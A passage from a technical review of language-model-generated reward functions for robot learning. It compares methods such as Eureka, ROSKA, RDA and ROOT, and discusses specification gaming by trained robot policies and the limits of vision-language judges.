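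The researchers narrowed each set of candidates to a pool of ten and evaluated families of three. They did not train policies on most of these candidates. For the drawer, they had two families, one "lightly curated" and one "minimally filtered". The table gives the average peak scores over eight seeds. The winner-change rate is the share of runs in which the best candidate changed during training.

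| Candidates | One reward | Warm-up, 50 epochs | Winner-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly curated | 0.145 | 0.207 | 0.875 |
| Minimally filtered | 0.211 | 0.639 | 0.500 |

Testing only single rewards would suggest that both pools were poor. With a warm-up, the minimally filtered pool did better than the structured rewards did under any rule. A reward that seems useless alone may therefore still be useful as one stage of a schedule.

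The paper gives no spread for these averages. If the runs varied about as much as those with the structured rewards, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of roughly 0.13. The lightly curated pool's gain of 0.062 would then be about half a standard error, which chance could easily produce. The minimally filtered pool's gain of 0.428 would be more than three standard errors, so it is probably real, although nobody has repeated the experiment with new seeds.

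It is less clear that changing winners explain the gains from switching. If they did, the pool whose winner changed more often should have gained more, but it gained much less. The winner-change rates are also no higher than expected from noise. If three equally good candidates won at random, the winner would differ between two checkpoints two thirds of the time, and would change at least once across four checkpoints 96% of the time. Showing that the best reward really changes would require reliable margins like those in the fork comparisons, not just a count of changes.

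### Why this is not a case for less filtering

The minimally filtered pool did better under both rules. Curation could remove useful rewards, although this result alone doesn't show that it does. For example, a person looking for a complete reward might discard one that only teaches the arm to approach the handle, even though it could make a good warm-up. URDP's uncertainty score carries a similar risk because it flags unusual reward terms.

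But this experiment can't show it. Wu and colleagues barely define the two levels of curation, so another researcher couldn't apply the same filter. The comparison also covers only one task and three rewards per level. The eight seeds show how much training luck affects those rewards, but not how other rewards with the same curation would perform. In the grid-world audit by Wang and colleagues, the choice of reward function explained nearly all the variation on one task. If the drawer task is similar, two families of three rewards could easily differ this much even with identical filtering.

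A proper test would draw many families at each level of curation from the same set of generated programs and train on all of them under the same rules. It would also have to specify who chooses the order of the rewards. Three candidates allow three ways of training on a single reward but six ordered pairs of a warm-up reward and a later one, so a good warm-up result could come partly from having more combinations to choose from.

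### Results that disagree between tables

For the lightly curated pool, the held-out schedule scores 0.125 in one of the paper's tables and 0.298 in another, both averaged over five seeds. The other results help show which score is more likely to be right.

According to the paper, training on one reward did better on the three selection seeds, so the held-out score should be for that rule. The rule averages 0.145 over all eight seeds, a total of 1.16. The five test seeds can't have averaged 0.298, because they alone would then total 1.49 and scores can't be negative. An average of 0.125 is plausible, since the other three seeds would then average 0.178.

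The higher figure would fit the 50-epoch warm-up, whose scores on the eight seeds add up to about 1.66. If it comes from those runs, the three selection seeds favored the wrong rule. On those seeds, one reward would have averaged 0.178 and the warm-up about 0.055, but on the five test seeds the warm-up would have averaged 0.298 and one reward 0.125. This is only a reconstruction, but it illustrates that three seeds can be too few to choose a rule reliably.

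For the minimally filtered pool, both tables list a held-out score of 0.800 for the selected schedule, which was the warm-up. That schedule averaged 0.639 over all eight seeds, so the three seeds used for selection must have averaged about 0.37. The 0.800 therefore comes from a favourable subset of the same runs, and 0.639 is the better estimate.

The paper also lists an "oracle" for each pool, meaning the best adaptive rule chosen with knowledge that a user wouldn't have. For the minimally filtered pool, the oracle result is 0.369, well below the ordinary warm-up, even though an oracle should be an upper limit. Wu and colleagues explain that the seeds and procedures differ, so the oracle need not be higher. The oracle covers only two runs for this pool and three for the other, so it is useless as an upper limit.

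Results for the structured rewards are also inconsistent. A "one-shot" rule, which commits to a single reward, averages 0.228 in the main comparison and 0.018 in the comparison with selectors, both with eight seeds. These discrepancies are a reason to check the logs for each seed before relying on a particular average, but they don't prove that the warm-up doesn't work.

### Tasks where the warm-up made no difference

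On the ball-balancing task, where every rule reached the maximum score, a warm-up could at most have made learning faster.

On the cube-stacking task, every rule failed, with or without a warm-up. Wu and colleagues also tried the pole-balancing task and the four-legged ant, and found no reliable benefit from a warm-up on either. The evidence for a warm-up therefore comes only from the drawer task, which was hard enough that one reward often failed, but not so hard that everything did.

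### Carrying a policy over to each new reward

*Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROSKA, which changes the reward several times during a search. Each time, training continues from a policy that has already learned something. Eureka instead trains a new policy for every candidate, so a reward has to work from the first random movements to the finished skill.

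It doesn't copy the old policy exactly. A fully trained network can be slow to learn something new, so ROSKA mixes it with a random one:

new weights = α × best earlier weights + (1 − α) × random weights

With α = 1 the new policy is an exact copy, and with α = 0 it starts from scratch. ROSKA then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes six rewards. PPO trains a policy on each for 500 epochs, and the best one continues for another 2,500.
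2. GPT-4o writes six new rewards based on the winner. For each of them, ROSKA tries 12 values of α, training for 200 epochs each time. It uses Bayesian optimisation to choose the values.
3. The best mixture for each reward trains for 300 more epochs, and the best of those six policies for another 2,500.
4. The new policy and reward replace the old pair only if they score higher. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat, for five rounds in total.

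This adds up to 80,300 epochs, compared with 90,000 for a Eureka search with the same number of rewards. About 72% of ROSKA's training goes into finding α.

On the cabinet task from Isaac Gym, the average score was 0.10 with the human-written reward, 0.31 with Eureka and 0.85 with ROSKA. ROSKA also did better than both on the five other tasks. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the mixture on three of them:

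| Share of old policy kept | Ant | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.25 | 7.24 | 9.56 |
| Half | 11.00 | 8.13 | 15.90 |
| All | 11.06 | 6.24 | 21.58 |
| Chosen by search | 12.07 | 9.10 | 24.34 |

For the robot hand, which has to turn an object, keeping the whole policy more than doubled the score. For the humanoid, it gave a lower average than starting from scratch, with a standard deviation of 3.76, so some runs probably failed badly. A hard switch carries the same risk, because a policy trained on one reward can be a bad starting point for another.

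ROSKA used slightly less training in total than Eureka but concentrated much more of it on one line of policies. After five rounds, its final policy can have had up to 15,000 epochs of training, compared with 3,000 for each Eureka policy. In a version with 74% of Eureka's training, Huang and colleagues kept the 12 trials of α but shortened the training that followed. The score for the robot hand fell from 24.3 to 14.4, still above Eureka's 9.5. Much of ROSKA's advantage on that task therefore seems to depend on long continued training. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on one good reward for 15,000 epochs, which would show how much changing the reward contributes.

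ROSKA also needs at least one working reward in the first round. On harder tasks such as the humanoid, all six initial rewards sometimes failed, and the researchers had to ask GPT-4o again until at least one worked.

As with RDA, a good final policy doesn't show that the last reward could train one from scratch. Testing that would take new training runs, as Cardenoso and Caarls did with the winning rewards from their searches.

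*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes another system, LaRes, which trains several policies at once, each with its own reward function. The policies learn from a shared store of experience, with the rewards recalculated for each policy. From time to time the language model rewrites the less successful reward functions, and their policies restart from the best policy. A bad new reward function therefore affects only one policy.

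The same benchmark study tested the simple version of carrying a policy over, in which each new candidate starts from the best policy so far. This was one of the 30 design choices, and it had no clear benefit by itself across nine tasks. Both ERA recipes include it, but no experiment tested either recipe without it. The study's software includes ROSKA, but the study left it out of its six-method comparison, so ROSKA's large lead over Eureka is reported only in the original ROSKA paper.

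## Task success without the intended behaviour

In one simulated task, a humanoid robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target without losing contact. When Lee and colleagues trained humanoids on rewards from Eureka, the package reached the target in 95% of attempts, but the robots threw it there instead of pushing it. The throws counted as successes because the task's success check depends only on where the package ends up.

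The human-written reward supplied with the task did worse. Its success rate was zero in the paper's detailed results, although a caption lists it as another success, achieved by kicking or throwing.

Most of the searches described so far select rewards by benchmark score. If a throw counts as success on the benchmark, the search does not favour a reward that teaches pushing.

### Judging each part of the task from video

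Lee and colleagues built Reward Design Agent (RDA) to catch such cases. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks (seven for the package) and writes several reward functions, each with terms for the subtasks.
2. A policy trains on each reward. GPT-5 then looks at frames from three of the policy's attempts, along with the values of the reward terms at those moments.
3. It marks each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the mark. The reward whose policy has the highest average wins the round.
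4. GPT-5 can reword one subtask. It then revises the winning reward to correct the problems it found, and the cycle repeats for five rounds.

In the package task, one early policy moved the package by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 gave it 0.5 for hand contact and reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the back of the package. It also changed the reward for moving the package. In simplified form, the new version is

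push reward = forward motion × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If either hand is far from the package, the smaller contact value is close to zero, so the robot gets almost no reward for pushing. In this search, the package was already reaching its target by the second round, and the later rounds improved how the robot moved it.

### Success and alignment on 16 tasks

The comparison covered 12 tabletop robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Eureka used the same language model, instructions and amount of training as RDA. Lee and colleagues measured alignment, meaning how closely a policy followed the instruction, by having a different model, GPT-4.1, rate videos of the final policies. The table shows averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

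| Reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 1 for success, otherwise 0 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On the tabletop tasks, RDA and Eureka did about equally well, though only RDA ever plugged in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's but succeeded less often. The results for individual humanoid tasks are more mixed.

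| Humanoid task | RDA success | RDA alignment | Eureka success | Eureka alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Deliver the package | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Go through a door | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Basketball layup | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

RDA's basketball policies got a perfect alignment rating from GPT-4.1 without ever scoring a basket. Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. GPT-4.1 was instructed to give the top rating only to videos in which the robot achieves every goal, so either the rating or the success check must be wrong. Without basketball, RDA's lead in alignment shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14, on three tasks with three seeds each.

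RDA's improvement in alignment seems to come mostly from analysing video. On the charger and package tasks, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, and splitting the instruction into subtasks added only another 0.02. Lee and colleagues also credit the subtasks with raising success from 0.83 to 1.00, but in their detailed results RDA's success rates for these two tasks average 0.83, which would mean no gain.

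The alignment measure may also favour RDA, because RDA selects rewards using scores from one vision-language model, and a model from the same company gives the final ratings. If both models miss the same mistakes, RDA will keep policies with those mistakes and still score well.

### What two human raters saw

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared benchmark scores with human judgement. Two of its authors watched 257 clips of policies from RDA, Eureka and the other methods in the study, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated each clip on two five-point scales. Completion is how fully the robot achieved the task, and naturalness is how closely the way it did so matched what the rater expected.

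The two raters agreed more on completion (a rank correlation of 0.83, from only 24 clips that both rated) than on naturalness (0.54, from only 17). When the same person unknowingly rated a clip twice, the correlations were 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness, so some of the disagreement about naturalness is inconsistency rather than a difference in taste.

The next table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

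| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo (mostly locomotion) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax (helping a person) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

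The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters' judgements were more favourable than the scores. They saw an arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target, so they probably missed some failures. On HumanoidBench, the raters' judgements were much harsher than the scores. The score there omits part of the intended behaviour, because it rewards upright forward movement that the raters did not regard as walking.

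Across all the tasks, only 11 of the 75 clips with a high completion rating had a low naturalness rating. But this count leaves out most of the humanoids, since a rater who sees a robot flailing is unlikely to judge its walk complete.

### Walking rewards that accept hopping

Of the 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The low-scoring policies looked strange too. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks, 70 were the lowest possible, so the result doesn't show that high scores lead to strange movement.

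A test without any learning gives better evidence. BIRD scripted two movements for the humanoid, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the nine learned policies. The scripts involved no training and no reward written by a language model, so the fault must lie in the reference reward.

The reward formula helps explain how a robot can succeed at a task without the intended behaviour. For walking, the reference reward multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort. *HumanoidBench* (2024), which introduced the tasks, uses a similar formula for climbing stairs, with full credit for speed at 1 metre per second or more. *MVR* (2026), a study of rewards from video, says walking speed is measured along a fixed axis of the simulated world, so a robot that hops backwards in the positive direction counts as moving forward.

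Rocking probably works because none of the terms can be negative. A backward swing earns little or nothing, but it doesn't cancel the reward from the forward swing. The simulated cyclist that rode in circles exploited the same lack of a penalty. Scoring the average speed over the whole attempt would rule out rocking but not backward hopping.

An Assistax robot trained to scratch a person's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the person's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) lists 100 newtons, less than a thirtieth of that force, as the point at which pain begins in the muscles of the forearm and shoulder. However, simulated contacts can produce unrealistic spikes in force.

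*Assistax* (2025) describes an optional preference reward that can reveal when a robot succeeds at a task without the intended behaviour. It specifies a preferred range of contact force and speed, and penalises repeated poking. The scratching robot scored poorly on it, but the search had selected rewards using the ordinary reference reward instead.

### Do odd gaits matter in a simulator?

Low naturalness is by itself a weak reason to reject a policy. A strange gait in a simulator arguably harms nobody, and a researcher comparing search methods may only want to know which one raises a given score the most. Some simulated bodies, such as the two-dimensional HalfCheetah, have no real counterpart whose gait they could match. People also disagree about what looks natural. The two raters were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax.

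The reply is less convincing for a policy that will run on a real robot. In the DrEureka experiment, a robot trained on a Eureka reward without a safety instruction did not move forward on the real track. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) tested how well controllers on a real humanoid followed commands and recovered from disturbances, and how much energy they used. An unusual gait that does well on such tests is probably fine. A flailing gait seems unlikely to do well, although nobody has run these tests on the flailing policies from HumanoidBench.

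Even in research done entirely in simulation, if a robot can score as high by rocking in place as by walking, a high score doesn't show that a search found a reward that teaches walking. Unintended behaviour can also be dangerous. For example, a robot that grips a patient's arm too hard could injure the patient.

### The reward, the yardstick and the instruction

A policy can do the wrong thing because of a flaw in the generated reward, in the criterion that the search or the researcher uses to judge the result, or in the task description, and each kind of flaw needs a different fix.

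If the generated reward is faulty but the success measure is sound, checking the agent's success rate can reveal the fault. The grid-world agent that walked in circles collected plenty of reward but rarely solved the task, so a search that ranked rewards by success would have dropped that reward. In such cases, it is sensible to ask the language model for another candidate.

A faulty success measure gives high scores to bad behaviour, whichever reward produced it. Trying more candidate rewards doesn't help and may make things worse, because a larger search is more likely to find one that exploits the fault. The remedy is to fix the measure. The scripted hopping suggests that a measure can be tested before any training by writing a policy that obviously does the wrong thing and seeing how it scores. Sometimes reading the code is enough to find the fault. *MVR* excluded some HumanoidBench tasks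 as poorly designed, including a barbell-lifting task whose reward had no adequate signal for lifting the barbell.

When a robot trained with Eureka threw the package, both the reward and the success check were at fault. The instruction required contact, but the reward encouraged throwing and the check counted the throw as a success. The prompts made this outcome likely. Lee and colleagues used Eureka to prompt GPT-5 for a reward that maximises the chance of task success, and they included the code for the success condition.

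The robot that leaned on the package is a different case, because its instruction doesn't mention hands. Lee and colleagues regard leaning as a violation, but a robot that leans on a package from behind is standing behind it, keeping contact and pushing. GPT-5 added the hands when it split up the task, and it asked for flat palms only after seeing the robot lean. It may have guessed correctly what people wanted, but a user who cares about hands should mention them in the instruction. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that task descriptions usually state what to achieve and leave out much of how to do it, and that some of its own descriptions were inaccurate.

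### Asking for a particular gait

The instruction can also ask only for a particular way of moving. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, asked for specific gaits, such as a trot and a pace. In a trot, a four-legged robot moves diagonally opposite legs together, and in a pace, it moves the legs on the same side together. Both can carry the robot forward at the same speed, so a score based on speed can't show which gait the robot used.

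ROOT trains every policy from scratch and keeps every experiment in a tree. Each entry contains the reward code, the trained policy, its measurements and a video model's description of what the robot did. Before writing a new reward, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads earlier entries, proposes a change, criticises the proposal and decides which reward to build on. If a line of revisions makes the movement worse, the search can go back to an earlier reward.

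Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other methods on seven tasks. They calculated an accuracy for each gait from the simulator's data, and three vision-language models rated videos from 1 to 5. The table covers the five gait tasks. The best result among the other five methods can come from a different method in each cell.

| Gait | ROOT accuracy | Best other accuracy | ROOT video rating | Best other rating |
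|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 86.8% | 79.6% | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Pace | 78.4% | 77.5% | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Canter | 70.5% | 70.8% | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| Sideways, like a crab | 47.7% | 65.2% | 4.44 | 3.67 |
| Creeping, like a spider | 35.5% | 54.4% | 3.89 | 3.89 |

ROOT was near the top on every gait, while each of the other methods failed badly on at least one. Eureka, for example, reached 79.6% accuracy on the trot but only about 1% on the canter and both animal gaits. On the two remaining tasks, which involved running forward as fast as possible, ROOT came first with the one-legged hopper and second with HalfCheetah.

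People also slightly preferred ROOT's videos, choosing them in 51% to 63% of non-tied comparisons on the canter and the two animal gaits. One might have expected a larger margin, because the comparisons pooled all the baselines, including some whose robots hardly performed the gait.

Memory of earlier experiments appears to be important. Without it, average accuracy on these three gaits fell from 51% to 11%, and without video feedback as well, it fell to 2%. But these figures come from testing selected policies with three seeds, not from repeating the search. Cardenoso and Caarls found that repeated searches can give very different rewards, so some of the differences could be luck.

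A trotting policy from ROOT did transfer to a real four-legged robot without further training, and it kept the robot's diagonal legs in step. In seven or eight trials of each controller, its rhythm was more regular than that of the manufacturer's controller or a policy trained on a hand-designed reward. The manufacturer's controller synchronised the diagonal legs more closely.

### What visual judges miss

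The ROOT experiment also shows how far video ratings can differ from measurements. The template method of Yu and colleagues got a video rating of 4.61 out of 5 for its trot, but its measured accuracy was 9.8%. LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences, got 3.94 with an accuracy of zero. Averaged over all seven tasks, the template method had the highest video rating of any baseline, even though its accuracy was below 15% on all three gaits of the four-legged robot.

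The accuracy measure is strict, however, because for the trot and the pace it multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping the right speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly. A policy that scores 0.56 on each gets 0.56⁴, or 9.8%. A low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the legs moved in the wrong order. It could also come from the wrong speed, which the video ratings did not cover.

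Force is especially hard to judge from images. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) tested 13 models that process images or video by training a linear formula to predict measured force from each model's internal representation. Most models detected when contact occurred but not how hard it was. The best model explained at most 17% of the variation in force, and on one of the two datasets most did worse than always guessing the average. The tests did not include the models that act as judges in RDA or BIRD, and a more complex formula might extract more information about force. Training one model on force measurements improved its tracking of changes in force, so images contain some of this information.

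Vision-language models also have trouble estimating speed. *QuantiPhy* (2025) introduced a benchmark of more than 3,300 examples in which these models estimate an object's size, speed or acceleration from video. Tristram and colleagues describe such models' estimates of these quantities as plausible but inaccurate. *RoboWorM* (2026) likewise found that vision-language models struggle to judge the physics of robot movement in generated videos.

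Judging gets harder as tasks become more delicate. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three visual reward models with human rankings of real robot attempts. When the robot had to pick something up and put it down, the models' rankings matched the human ones on 72% to 77% of pairs. For tool use, they matched on 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one video, a robot that had to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave high rewards. One of the models prompted GPT-5, which is also RDA's judge.

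In the BIRD study, the visual judge was least accurate on the best policies. On high-scoring clips, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Some of the judge's low ratings may have been justified, because a policy can score highly by hopping backwards, but the human raters could mark down the same clips for the same reason. A judge that can't separate good policies from very good ones gives the search little guidance in its later rounds.

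Even a judge that detects a failure may not identify its cause. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model reviewing a humanoid's attempts to lift a box detected that the robot pushed the box away. It didn't connect this with the arms sweeping against the sides of the box, so its revisions never fixed the problem.

Training directly on a visual judge's ratings adds the risk that the policy learns to exploit them. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes an experiment in which training against a fixed learned reward could raise both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

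BIRD recommends giving the judge measurements it can't otherwise see, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed. This should help, but someone has to know which measurements matter. A user who already knows that contact force matters can also add a force limit to the benchmark score, and that check doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

The values shown to the judge also have to measure what their names suggest. RDA's judge sees the values of the reward terms, which are calculated by code that GPT-5 wrote. In the revised package reward, "hand contact" is based on the hand's distance from the middle of the package's back. It falls off as exp(−5 × distance in metres), and the code also checks that the hand is on the correct side. A hand hovering 10 centimetres behind the package gets about 0.6. A robot could therefore keep leaning on the package with its torso, hold both hands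 nearby and still collect more than half of the pushing reward, while the judge would see values suggesting fairly good contact.
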